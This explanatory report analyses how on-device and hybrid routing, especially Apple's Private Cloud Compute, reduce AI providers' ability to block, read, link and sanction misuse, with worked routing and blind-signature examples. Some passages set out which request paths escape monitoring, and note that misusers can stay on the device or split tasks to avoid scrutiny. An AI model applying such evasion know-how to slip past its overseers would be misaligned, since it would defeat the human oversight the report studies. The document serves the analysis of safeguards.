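# Hybrid on-device and cloud routing: how much server-side oversight of language models it restores

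## What can a provider see and do when a language model runs on its servers?

A large language model is a program that takes a written request and produces an answer. The largest models run in data centres. An app sends the user's text over the internet to a server, which runs the model and sends back the answer. Smaller models can run on the user's phone or laptop, so the text does not have to leave the device. Some products do both. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on the iPhone, iPad and Mac, answers what it can on the device and passes harder requests to larger models on Apple's servers.

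People mostly weigh this choice in terms of speed, cost and privacy. It also fixes how much the provider, meaning the company that offers the model, can do about misuse. *Server-side oversight* is everything a provider can do because a model runs on its servers. It has six parts:

1. *Blocking* a request or an answer. A filter cuts off a reply that has begun to list the steps for culturing a pathogen.
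2. *Reading* content. A reviewer opens a flagged conversation to find out whether its author is a novelist or a stalker.
3. *Linking* requests by the same user. Fifty innocuous chemistry questions turn out to come from one person in one week.
4. *Sanctioning* an account. The provider bans someone who uses the model to run a romance scam.
5. *Learning* from aggregate patterns. A new jailbreak (a wording that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) turns up in thousands of conversations within a day.
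6. *Patching* the model or its filters. The provider changes a filter, and the jailbreak stops working for everybody that afternoon.

Reading, linking and sanctioning together make up *abuse monitoring*, the part of oversight that detects misuse by examining requests and then acts on it. A filter can block a request without keeping a record of any requests, but linking requires some record of earlier requests to compare with the new one.

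### Conventional practice in 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish rules for what they check and what they keep. The first checks are automated. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, lists classifiers (models that score text for a type of harm), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a fingerprint of an uploaded file with fingerprints of known illegal material.

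The provider's options after that depend on what it stores. Businesses reach the models through an API, an interface for other companies' software. By default, OpenAI logs API use to monitor for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the protection of its services requires it. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the classifiers' results for them. Anthropic changed its rules during the year. In *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, it promised API customers automatic deletion within 30 days. In the more recently worded *API and data retention*, it commits to storing no prompts or outputs by default, except for a short list of its most capable models.

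Anthropic keeps flagged conversations much longer. When its classifiers mark a business customer's chat as a violation, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets the same periods for consumers. Anthropic may therefore still have the score for five years after it deletes the conversation.

People mostly review activity that has already been flagged. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who look at the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because a classifier can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. Reviewers can dismiss the flag, pass it up for closer review or ban the user. OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts, and it tries to stop the user from opening new ones. When conversations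 point to an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Anthropic restricts human access more tightly for the data it must retain for its most capable models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read those conversations by default, a small set of approved reviewers can access them only through a controlled path, and a tamper-proof log records every access.

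Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). At that rate, software must be handling most of the bans. Banned users filed 52,000 appeals and won 1,700. The total number of bans is a poor measure of misuse, because it can include people who only broke the rule on supported countries and leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch.

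A provider can also study the accounts it bans and use the findings to improve its safeguards. Anthropic compared attackers' techniques across 832 banned accounts for which it had enough detail. It found that malicious users had begun to apply AI in the later and more complex stages of their cyber operations, a trend that would be hard to establish from any one account. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic writes that it used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards.

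The most drastic way to patch a model is to withdraw it. Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this in June 2026, after the Trump administration had declared its most advanced models a security risk and barred non-US users from them. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) dates the withdrawal to the evening of 12 June and the return of one of the models, Claude Fable 5, to 1 July. Anthropic was responding to government action rather than a pattern of misuse, but the episode suggests how fast a provider can act when every copy of a model is on servers.

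### A case that only linking exposed

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach.

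The individual prompts also looked harmless. One, as approximated by Anthropic, told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights grounded in real data, with complete reasoning. The purpose became clear when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic noticed identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and synchronised timing across accounts. The operators had tried to avoid detection by buying access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

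This is Anthropic's own account of its competitors, and the company uses it to argue for export controls on chips. Anthropic mentions corroboration from industry partners for only some of the attributions, so a sceptic could doubt which laboratory was behind which accounts. There is less reason to doubt the detection itself, which matters more for oversight because nothing in any one of those prompts, judged alone, would have justified a classifier blocking it.

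Much of the evidence also came from outside the text of prompts and responses. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using network addresses, request metadata and indicators about infrastructure. Attribution would have been far harder for a provider that could read every prompt but could not tell which accounts shared a credit card or an address.

OpenAI likewise says that a message related to violence may seem harmless until a reviewer reads it alongside others from the same person. The company also acts against groups of accounts. OpenAI (2026) describes a cluster of accounts, likely of Chinese origin, that it banned for producing comments and political cartoons against US technology policy.

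### What a zero-retention contract removes

Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot let a supplier store their data, so both companies offer them zero data retention (ZDR), a contract under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. These contracts are a natural experiment because they remove part of the provider's oversight while the model stays on a server.

OpenAI requires customers to get prior approval, and they then take on responsibility for their own users' compliance. A related option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps customer content out of the monitoring logs. Under all such arrangements, OpenAI still scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and retains flagged images for manual review. Anthropic's exceptions are wider. It still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these contracts, and it may hold flagged inputs and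 outputs for up to two years.

Under a zero-retention contract, a provider can still block requests, because its filters run while the request is in memory, but it mostly can't link one request to another. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually, and that some serious risks show only across several. Anthropic had already acted on the same concern by designating its most capable systems as "Covered Models" from June 2026. Its *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days' retention for them on every platform. One of its reasons is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect that these are related.

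Customers disliked Anthropic's retention rule, and OpenAI took the opportunity to preview an alternative. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two policies on 19 August. OpenAI's new system, Private Safety Processing, runs automated checks across related interactions while the content stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under keys that the customer holds. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but none of the text. At the start of September, Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The data can sit in the customer's own cloud account, automated systems analyse a rolling window of it, and the flags go to the customer's staff. Until that system is ready, eligible customers may use the newest generally available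 models under zero retention.

Both companies keep some oversight. After notifying a particular customer in writing, OpenAI may retain content that its classifiers flag and have people review it, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic still applies its classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic under its temporary zero-retention offer, and it can withdraw the offer.

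Two competitors, both under commercial pressure to keep no data, decided that they could stop having their own staff read conversations but still needed to link them. Their solution depends on the customer to review alerts. A bank has a security team that can open a flagged conversation and decide whether an employee has misused the model. A person with a phone has no such team, and the person who would receive the alert may be the one misusing the model.

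### When the model runs on the device

Moving the model onto the user's machine reduces oversight much more than a contract does. The provider never receives the requests, so it can't read or link them. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* presents this as a security benefit, because data that exists only on users' devices offers no central point to attack. But there is also no central point from which anyone could notice a pattern, such as a best-of-N attacker trying thousands of variations overnight.

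When the model runs on the user's device, the provider also loses the evidence it needs to sanction misuse. It may still have an account for the user and could close it, but it would have to learn of the misuse from another source, such as a police inquiry. Closing the account may not stop the model, because software already on the disk can run without a login. The provider can learn about patterns across users only from what they choose to send in, such as bug reports, and from whatever statistics the device shares.

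Running the model on a user's device weakens blocking and patching less. The model keeps its trained tendency to refuse certain requests, and the provider can ship a filter with it. But the user controls the hardware, so a determined person can probe both safeguards for as long as they like or try to remove them. The provider can still send patches as software updates, but each fix takes effect on a device only when that device installs it. A switch-off on the evening of 12 June would have left the model running on every phone that was offline that night.

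### Hybrid routing and private servers

*Hybrid routing* means deciding, for each request or each feature, whether a local model or a server model answers. *Escalation* means sending a request from the device to a server model. Whether escalation restores oversight of the requests sent, which tend to be the demanding ones, depends on the kind of server that receives them.

The operator of an *ordinary server* can read and store requests. OpenAI and Anthropic may promise some customers not to, but a zero-retention contract does not remove the technical ability. Apple objects that outsiders generally cannot verify such a promise, and that a new software version could start logging sensitive data by mistake. A *private server* is designed so that its operator cannot read or keep requests. Apple's version, *Private Cloud Compute* (PCC), handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding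 for the on-device model, and it combines most of the techniques below.

A *node* is a single server, or a protected virtual machine, that decrypts and answers requests. Normal web encryption often ends before the node, at a machine that distributes traffic through the data centre and could log everything passing through it. If the device instead encrypts its request to a key that only the node holds, the machines in between can forward the request but can't decrypt it.

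The node still needs the plain text to run the model. A *trusted execution environment* protects the text at that stage by isolating memory and code in hardware, so the machine's operator cannot inspect them even with administrator rights. Some commercial processors have this feature built in, such as Intel processors with SGX.

Isolation does little to protect requests if the isolated software copies them to the provider. With *attestation*, the server's hardware signs a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it is running, and the device checks this before sending any data. The device can look up the fingerprint in a *transparency log*, a public, append-only record of the software versions that servers may run. Apple also promises what it calls *verifiable transparency*, which means that outsiders can inspect the server software and check that the same software is in production.

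Two further techniques hide who sent a request. One is a *relay*, a third party that forwards encrypted requests to the provider without the sender's network address, usually using a standard called Oblivious HTTP. The relay can see the address but cannot decrypt the request.

An *anonymous token* proves that a device may use the service but doesn't reveal whose device it is. The usual method is a blind signature. The device scrambles the token with a random number, the provider signs the scrambled version, and the device removes the random number. This leaves a valid signature on a token the provider has never seen. When the device later sends the token with a request, the provider can verify the signature but cannot tell which device it signed the token for.

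The relay and the anonymous token reduce oversight because they withhold network addresses and account details, which were much of what let Anthropic connect the 24,000 accounts in the distillation case. A private server could in principle restore some oversight in two ways. An *in-server safety check* is a classifier or rule that examines requests or answers inside the server. A *disclosure exception* is a rule under which the server reveals certain flagged content to people outside it.

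The two simplest arrangements mark the ends of the range within which any hybrid system falls:

| Function | Server-only service (ordinary server) | Device-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Full: filters run on every request, even under zero-retention contracts | Weakened: refusals and filters ship with the model, on hardware the user controls |
| Reading | Available for stored or flagged content; restricted by zero-retention contracts | None |
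| Linking | Available across requests and accounts while the provider keeps records | None |
| Sanctioning | Warnings, limits and bans, including a user's other accounts | Almost none: the provider lacks evidence, and a ban need not stop a local model |
| Learning in aggregate | Broad: trends across users and banned accounts | Slight: voluntary reports and any statistics the device shares |
| Patching | Fast: one change or withdrawal reaches all users | Survives, but slower: each device must install the update |

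## Which requests leave the device, and which can the provider never read?

A hybrid system falls between a server-only service and a model confined to the device, and which it is closer to depends on where each request goes. By design, Apple cannot read requests that the device answers itself or those sent to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). It can read web searches that Siri passes to Apple's Search service and anything users agree to share to help improve Apple's products. If the user sends a request to ChatGPT, OpenAI rather than Apple may be able to read it.

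The system decides where to send a request before anyone has judged whether it is harmful. The decision usually depends on how hard the request is, what an answer would cost, how private the material is, or what a user or developer has chosen.

### How a hybrid system picks a model

Under the simplest rule, the developer assigns each feature to a model in advance. For example, proofreading might run on the device and turning notes into a table might run on the server. All text sent to a given feature then takes the same route, whatever it contains. Apple mostly uses this rule. It adds little overhead, and engineers can test each feature on the model that will serve it, but it is crude because it sends a two-line email and a ten-page report to the same model for a summary.

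Research systems more often decide request by request, by predicting how much better the server's answer would be. The device escalates a request *x* if

*S*(*x*) − *L*(*x*) > *t*

where *S*(*x*) is the expected quality of the server's answer, *L*(*x*) is the expected quality of the local model's answer, and *t* is a threshold that the developer sets. A higher threshold keeps more requests on the device, which saves money and costs some quality.

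The scores below are invented to illustrate the rule. They run from 0 to 1, and the example assumes that neither model refuses any request.

| Request | Local quality | Server quality | Gain | Route if *t* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofread an email | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | Device |
| Plan a trip under five constraints | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.35 | Server |
| Summarise a long contract | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Server |
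| Write a threatening message to an ex-partner | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.03 | Device |
| Write the opening message of a romance scam | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.07 | Device |
| Find a way to break into a company's software | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Server |

Total quality would be 5.41 if the server answered all six requests in the table, and 3.95 if the local model did. The router gets 5.30, or 98% of the server's total, while sending only half of the requests to the server, which is a good tradeoff for the developer. But three of the six requests are misuse, and the router sends only one of those to the server.

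*ConsRoute* (2026), a design for dividing requests among the device, nearby servers and the cloud, uses a closely similar rule. The system keeps a request on the smaller model if it predicts that the answer will be consistent with the larger model's, and forwards the request otherwise. The larger model is thus the standard of quality, even though it can also be wrong.

The router has to choose a model before either one has answered, so it must learn to predict the quality of the answer. *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning* (2025) describes the most common procedure, which has two stages. Engineers first improve the local model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same problem and training makes the better ones more likely. They then train a separate classifier, often itself a language model, to act as the router. For each training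 prompt they collect an answer from the local model and one from the cloud model, and the classifier learns to recognise the prompts that the local model can solve. The training labels record whether the local model succeeds, so they don't teach the classifier anything about harm. Better training in the first stage also sends fewer prompts to the server, because the local model can solve more of them.

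Other rules rely on the local model's confidence. The local model attempts the request, the system estimates how good the answer is, and it sends the request to the cloud if the estimate falls below a threshold. The estimate can draw on whether several attempts at the same question agree. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026), an overview of how devices and servers can share this work, favors such estimates over fixed rules about a request's length or format. A short question can be very hard, and an attached photo may be essential or irrelevant.

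The same overview includes cost and speed among the factors that affect routing. A system might send a request to the cloud when the connection is fast and answer the same request on the device when the network is congested. Each choice also affects the next one, because the text of a conversation accumulates wherever the last answer came from, and switching models means sending that text along or doing without it. The system may send only part of the input, so a server that joins a conversation halfway may see much less of it than the reviewers at OpenAI, who look at a flagged message together with the messages around it.

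A developer can also route by privacy and keep requests that contain health records or home addresses on the device, however hard they are. This rule hinders oversight because a stalker's requests also contain personal data about the victim, so they would stay on the device too. Apple applies the idea more to stored data than to whole requests. According to Apple (2026), the Spotlight index, which lets the system search a user's messages, files and photos, works entirely on the device. When a request goes to PCC, Apple promises that the servers process only the data relevant to it.

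Finally, people can choose where a request runs. Shortcuts, Apple's app for building small automations, lets users pick the on-device model, PCC or ChatGPT from a menu. Developers make a similar choice in their apps' code.

### Why these rules miss most easy misuse

In the table of invented scores, the router sends the break-in request to the cloud because it is difficult. A threat takes two sentences, which a small model can write about as well as a large one. Much fraud and harassment consists of easy writing like this, repeated many times, so a rule based on the gain in quality will leave most of it on the device.

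*ConsRoute* assigns "complex or high-risk queries" to the cloud, but "high-risk" could as easily refer to a medical question where a wrong answer does harm as to misuse. It bases escalation on whether the two models' answers would be consistent, so if both would write the same convincing scam letter, the request stays on the device.

Depending on how the developer scores answers, refusals could unintentionally keep requests on the device or send them to the server. If the server model refuses harmful requests more reliably than the local model, and the developer measures quality by user satisfaction, sending a harmful request to the server lowers the expected score because the user is more likely to be refused. A router trained on those scores would learn to keep such requests on the device. A router that relies on the local model's confidence could instead treat a refusal as a failed attempt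 and send the request to the server.

A serious counterargument is that the worst misuse tends to be hard. A person who wants help with a new pathogen, or with a long intrusion into a well-defended network, needs the strongest model available, so routing by difficulty would send many of these requests to a server. Anthropic's study of banned accounts lends this some support, since it found malicious users applying AI to more complex stages of their cyber operations. But the argument holds only if someone can examine the request once it arrives, so sending it to a private server helps little.

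It also depends on the gap between local and server models, and both are improving. In 2026 Apple introduced an on-device model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), of which it uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time so that it can run on a phone. Apple's human graders preferred the updated version of its smaller, 3-billion-parameter on-device model on 45.6% of text prompts and the 2025 version on 23.3%. The main server model's margin over its predecessor was wider, at 64.7% to 8.7%. Apple tested each model against its own predecessor, so these results don't show whether the local models are catching up. Either way, more tasks are becoming possible on the device, and a scammer needs only a model that is good enough for the scam.

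A developer could route requests by risk, using a classifier on the device to send suspicious ones to an ordinary server for examination. But the people it was meant to catch could try to disable it, like any other filter on their own device. It might also flag harmless requests, so a novelist writing a murder scene could lose the privacy that Apple advertises. Sending the flagged requests to a private server instead would preserve that privacy, but the provider couldn't read them.

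### Apple's division of work in macOS 15.4

Apple says in general terms that simpler tasks run on the device and more complex ones on PCC. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan et al., 2026) identifies which features run where. The researchers disabled a security protection on a Mac mini to observe messages between Apple's background programs, then tried the features of Apple Intelligence and noted which ones contacted PCC.

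| Feature in macOS 15.4 | Where it ran |
|---|---|
| Writing Tools: proofread | Device |
| Writing Tools: rewrite | Device |
| Writing Tools: make friendly, professional or concise | Device |
| Writing Tools: summarise | PCC |
| Writing Tools: create key points | PCC |
| Writing Tools: make a list | PCC |
| Writing Tools: make a table | PCC |
| Writing Tools: custom instruction | PCC |
| Mail: automatic preview summary | Device |
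| Mail: summarise | PCC |
| Mail: smart reply | PCC |
| Image generation | Device |
| Genmoji (custom emoji) | Device |
| Photo clean-up | Device |

Seven of the 14 features used PCC, but the share of requests that used it could be quite different, because people may proofread every day and seldom ask for a table.

Harder tasks generally go to PCC and easier ones stay on the device, though PCC also handles some fairly simple tasks, such as summarising an email. The division doesn't depend on how someone might use the result. For example, a scammer can have the device make a clumsy letter impersonating a bank sound professional. Custom instructions went to PCC, and they offer the most room for misuse because users can ask for almost anything.

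Dittmar and colleagues give conflicting accounts of Mail's automatic preview summaries. Their table lists the summaries as local, but in their discussion they write that enabling Apple Intelligence causes all of a user's emails to be summarised and therefore sent to a PCC node. If the discussion is right, the contents of an entire inbox travel to PCC without the user requesting a summary. The table is more specific, because it records this feature separately from the summaries that a user requests, but that doesn't prove it correct.

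The researchers also traced how the system decides where to process a request. A request from any app first reaches a background program for Apple Intelligence. Another program then decides whether PCC is necessary, and the system contacts PCC only if the local models cannot handle that type of request. The device does not tell the user about this decision, and the researchers found no setting that would restrict Apple Intelligence to local models. They confirmed that an iPhone with iOS 26.2 used the same implementation.

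A user who doesn't know where a request is going can't adjust their behaviour accordingly. If requests went to an ordinary server, careless misusers would often reveal themselves there. Under Apple's design their requests go to PCC, where the provider can't read them, so their carelessness doesn't help oversight.

### What has changed in the current systems

Apple has since moved image generation to PCC. Two of its current models run on the device and three run on PCC, including one that creates and edits images, which Apple also developed for Genmoji. In September 2026 Apple confirmed that when a user types a description into Image Playground, its image-making app, the device now sends that description to PCC. Harmful image requests that once stayed on a Mac may therefore leave it now, but Apple has no more access to them than before. The device still ranks notifications by importance locally.

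The larger change is Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant that Apple announced in June 2026. Earlier Apple Intelligence features were mostly narrow tools, such as a button that summarises a text. Siri AI holds open-ended conversations, answers questions on almost any topic and acts inside apps, which makes it much more like the chatbots that people misuse today.

Its routing also differs from the older pattern. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* explains that a request may run on the device or go to PCC, which analyses it to determine the best way to respond. That may be to handle it on the device after all or to search the web. Apple's guide for the Mac describes the reverse order, in which Apple Intelligence analyses whether a request can run on the device and draws on PCC for more complex ones. Both descriptions may be accurate for different features, so a request answered on the device may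 still have gone to a server first to be routed.

A request's route can also depend on where the user lives and which features they have switched on. Without Siri AI, Siri doesn't send requests to PCC and processes them on the device whenever possible. Apple said in June that Siri AI would not initially be available on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, or on any device in China.

App developers have become part of the routing system as well. Dittmar and colleagues noted that PCC had no interface for outside developers, but Apple announced one in June. Developers had already gained access to the on-device model in 2025. They can now switch to a PCC model by changing one line of code, provided that their app has had fewer than two million downloads. In a video for developers, Apple (2026) sets out the differences:

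| | On-device model | PCC model |
|---|---|---|
| Works offline | Yes | No |
| Request limit | None | Daily limit per user, higher for iCloud+ subscribers |
| Text it can handle at once | 4,096 tokens, or 8,192 on newer devices with the 2026 software | 32,768 tokens |
| Extended reasoning before answering | No | Yes, at three levels |

A token is a piece of text, often somewhat shorter than a word. The limits also affect routing, since a long document won't fit into the local model, whatever the developer prefers. Someone who wants thousands of variations of a scam message will reach the daily limit on PCC, whereas the local model can keep generating them. People who misuse models for simple, high-volume tasks therefore have a practical reason to stay on the device, even if they aren't thinking about surveillance.

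MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026) reports that Apple's programming framework now also lets apps call Claude and Google's Gemini the same way they call Apple's own models. Two apps may look alike to the user even though one sends text to PCC and the other to a server that Anthropic or Google can read.

### What users can find out for themselves

Users can check some of this afterwards in the "Apple Intelligence & PCC Report", which an iPhone, iPad or Mac can keep for either the last 15 minutes or the last seven days. According to Apple, the report shows the requests that left the device for PCC, including any from a paired watch. If the user has enabled extensions, which connect Apple Intelligence to outside services such as ChatGPT, it also includes requests sent to those services. The user can export the report as a file and open it in a text reader.

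Few people seem to have found much in the Apple Intelligence report. heise's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare* describes reports that often stayed empty even after heavy use of the writing tools, and cites a survey by the Apple blog 9to5Mac in which only 15% of respondents found any content. This fits the finding that proofreading and rewriting ran on the device, but the reports could also have been empty because they cover only 15 minutes by default on the Mac. The survey's respondents were also not a random sample, since they were blog readers who chose to answer. Siri AI and the move of image generation to PCC should make empty reports less common.

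The report gives the user a record that Apple does not have. Customers could use it to check where their data went, and police could use it if they seized an unlocked phone, but it does not help a provider look for misuse across millions of users.

### Four paths and their readers

A request can end up in one of four places, and a different set of people can read its text in each. Apple often receives some information about a request even when it cannot read the text.

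| Path | Examples in Apple's system | Who can read the text | What else Apple receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device only | Ranking notifications; calls to the on-device model | The user, anyone with access to the unlocked device, and the app in use | Nothing about the text by default; for Siri, the category of request and whether it succeeded |
| Private server | Image Playground; complex Siri AI requests; developers' calls to PCC | The same people; by design, nobody at Apple | Approximate size, the feature used and the time taken |
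| Apple's ordinary servers | Web searches through Siri; data from users who opt in to product improvement | Apple, including human graders for some of the opted-in data | Category, device details and approximate location, under a changing random identifier |
| Another company's ordinary server | The ChatGPT extension; apps that call Claude or Gemini | That company, within the limits of its contracts | For the ChatGPT extension, mainly the number and size of requests |

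On the *device-only path*, the provider has nothing to read, but a record may still exist. Apple stores a history of Siri interactions on the device. For people who use Siri AI with iCloud, it also copies conversations in the Siri app to their other devices, using end-to-end encryption so that Apple can't read them. Someone who takes the phone and can unlock it may find this record. The app in which the user typed the request also had the text, and its developer may have programmed the app to send a copy elsewhere.

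The *private-server path* lets the device use a strong model without letting anyone else read the request. Attestation and the relay are among the protections meant to ensure this. Apple also uses private information retrieval, for example to suggest images and Genmoji. With this technique, a server returns the matching entry from a database without learning what the device asked for. Apple does not see the text of a request on either path.

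Apple's *ordinary-server path* is narrower than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. When someone asks Siri to search the web or play an album, Apple stores the query and uses it to improve its search features, unless the user has turned that off. Siri may also send speech to Apple for processing, but Apple keeps the recording only if the user opts in. According to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, Apple may then store everything the user says or types to Siri, and the answers, for up to two years, and graders review a subset. For people who use the Siri app, opting in can also include their conversation history, so Apple may receive text that it couldn't read on PCC.

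Even so, this path lets Apple read some requests but gives it little that would count as abuse monitoring. The graders' job is to judge whether Siri answered correctly. Apple files the data under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't tied to an account, so a reviewer who came across a stalker's request could not easily find the same person's requests from the day before and would have no account to ban. People who plan to misuse Siri are also unlikely to volunteer their conversations for review.

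The amount of oversight on the *other company's path* depends on whether the user has signed in. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* (December 2025) describes the extension, which is off by default. Once it is on, Siri can suggest ChatGPT for a request and asks before sending anything, unless the user has turned off confirmation.

When someone makes a request without a ChatGPT account, OpenAI receives the text and any attachments, but the user's network address is hidden. OpenAI also receives details such as the type of device and a general location, which it can use to prevent fraud. It must not store the request or its answer unless the law requires it. OpenAI writes in *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations* that it processes these conversations only to give a safe response and to comply with the law. That would allow filters that block a harmful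 answer. But with no stored text, address or account, OpenAI would struggle to connect one request with the next, much as it does with customers on zero-retention contracts.

A user who connects a ChatGPT account gives up most of that protection. OpenAI applies the account's settings and can save the conversation in the chat history. It can then read the user's requests, link them to each other and sanction the account, as it can with any other ChatGPT account. Of all Apple Intelligence requests, the ones subject to the most oversight are therefore those sent outside Apple's system to ChatGPT by users who have chosen to connect an account.

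### How much misuse could anyone read?

Apple doesn't publish the share of requests on each path, and it cannot know what share of the requests it never sees are misuse. The following numbers are therefore invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose users of a hybrid system make 1,000 requests that a provider would want to stop. Of these, 700 stay on the device, 200 go to a private server and 100 go to an ordinary server run by Apple or another company. Then 30% of the requests leave the device, but only 10% could be read by anyone at a provider. Treating every request sent to the cloud as readable would overestimate the readable share by a factor of three.

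The general formula multiplies two shares:

readable share = (share that leaves the device) × (share of those requests that reach an ordinary server)

In the example, the readable share is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, or 10%. Escalating more requests does not necessarily raise it. If the provider lowered its threshold so that 600 requests left the device instead of 300, and all the additional ones went to the private server, the readable share would still be 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1.

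The 10% also assumes that people don't choose their path with scrutiny in mind. Some will. Suppose that a certain share of the misuse comes from careful users, who would otherwise have been spread across the paths like everyone else but now keep all of their requests on the device:

| Share of misuse from careful users | Requests that leave the device | Readable requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 (30%) | 100 (10%) |
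| 20% | 240 (24%) | 80 (8%) |
| 50% | 150 (15%) | 50 (5%) |
| 80% | 60 (6%) | 20 (2%) |

A count of requests may also understate the loss, because careful users are probably more dangerous than careless ones. In the second row, careful users make 200 of the 1,000 requests. Suppose each of those requests does five units of harm and each of the others does one. The total harm is 200 × 5 + 800 = 1,800 units. The 80 readable requests all come from careless users, so they account for 80 units, or 4.4% of the harm. If nobody had changed their behaviour, readable requests would have accounted for 10%.

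A careful user who stays on the device has to make do with a weaker model. That disadvantage is a large part of the case for hybrid oversight, because it should drive ambitious misuse towards the servers. A private server removes much of it. If the 200 requests from careful users all went there, 440 of the 1,000 requests would leave the device, up from 300, but the number the provider could read would still fall to 80. A user can also divide a task so that only harmless parts reach the server.

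The number of readable requests is an upper limit on how many a provider could catch, because a classifier has to flag them and someone has to be able to act on the result. If 60 of the 100 readable requests in the original example came through an extension used without an account, the receiving company could filter them but would have no account to ban. Only the other 40, or 4% of all requests, would be under oversight similar to that of a conventional server.

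## How does Apple's Private Cloud Compute answer a request without showing it to Apple?

A Private Cloud Compute (PCC) node has to decrypt a request before it can run the model, so Apple can't protect these requests the way it protects iMessages, which its servers forward without needing to decrypt.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute keeps a user's identity separate from their request. The service that checks the user's device never receives the request, and the machine that decrypts the request receives no account name or network address. Apple also designed that machine so that staff can't see the text it processes and the text doesn't remain there after the answer is sent.

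Suppose a woman pastes a long letter from her doctor into the Notes app on her Mac and asks for a summary, a task that goes to PCC. The Mac needs permission to use PCC before it can send the letter.

### Two tokens instead of a login

Most online AI services give each customer an account or a key and count usage against it. Apple also has to stop outsiders from using its servers for free, but an account name on every request would let Apple link the requests to one another. Apple therefore checks the device once and lets it use anonymous tokens to authorize its requests.

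The Mac first proves to Apple's *Identity Service* that it is genuine Apple hardware with a suitable operating system. The Identity Service then issues a *Token Granting Token* (TGT), which works like a membership card with no name on it. *Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Identity Service is the only part of PCC that a device contacts without going through the relay. The Identity Service can therefore see the Mac's network address, and it issues the TGT for a particular user on a particular device. Apple learns that the user may use PCC, but not what she will send.

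The Mac next sends the TGT through the relay to a separate *Token Granting Service*, which checks it and returns a batch of *One-Time Tokens*, each meant to authorize a single request. Zhou and colleagues found that a Mac mini running macOS 26 kept about 50 One-Time Tokens, which expired after roughly 12 hours, while a TGT lasted at least several days. Dittmar and colleagues got enough One-Time Tokens from one TGT for about 1,000 requests before the service stopped issuing more until the next day.

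Zhou and colleagues suspect that Apple has the Mac present One-Time Tokens instead of the TGT itself to keep the TGT from becoming an identifier. If the Mac openly attached the same TGT to every request, Apple could tell that Monday's medical summary and Thursday's letter to a divorce lawyer came from the same device, even without knowing the woman's name. One-Time Tokens give each request a different number.

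### Why Apple can't match a token to the person who received it

With an ordinary signature, Apple could record each token's number next to the user's name. With a blind signature, it never sees the number.

Apple's tokens follow Privacy Pass, an internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols* specifies a version based on RSA, a widely used form of public-key cryptography. Only the holder of the private key can produce an RSA signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.

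RSA works with remainders after division. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but the method also works with small numbers. Suppose the divisor is 33, the private key is 7 and the public key is 3. To sign a number, the service raises it to the 7th power and divides by 33. The remainder is the signature. To check it, anyone can raise the signature to the 3rd power and divide by 33 again, and the remainder should be the original number.

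Suppose the Mac's token is the number 5:

1. The Mac picks a random number, here 2, and disguises the token by computing 5 × 2³ = 40. The remainder is 7, and the Mac sends only the 7.
2. The service confirms that the Mac is eligible and signs the 7. Since 7⁷ = 823,543, the remainder is 28, which it sends back.
3. The Mac divides 28 by its random number and gets 14.
4. The Mac now has a valid signature on the 5, because 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5.

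In general, let *N* be the number to divide by, *e* the public key, *d* the private key, *m* the token and *r* the random number. The device sends *m* × *r*^*e*, and the service signs it:

(*m* × *r*^*e*)^*d* = *m*^*d* × *r* (mod *N*)

The keys are chosen so that raising *r* to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back *r*. When the device removes *r*, it is left with *m*^*d*, the ordinary signature on its token.

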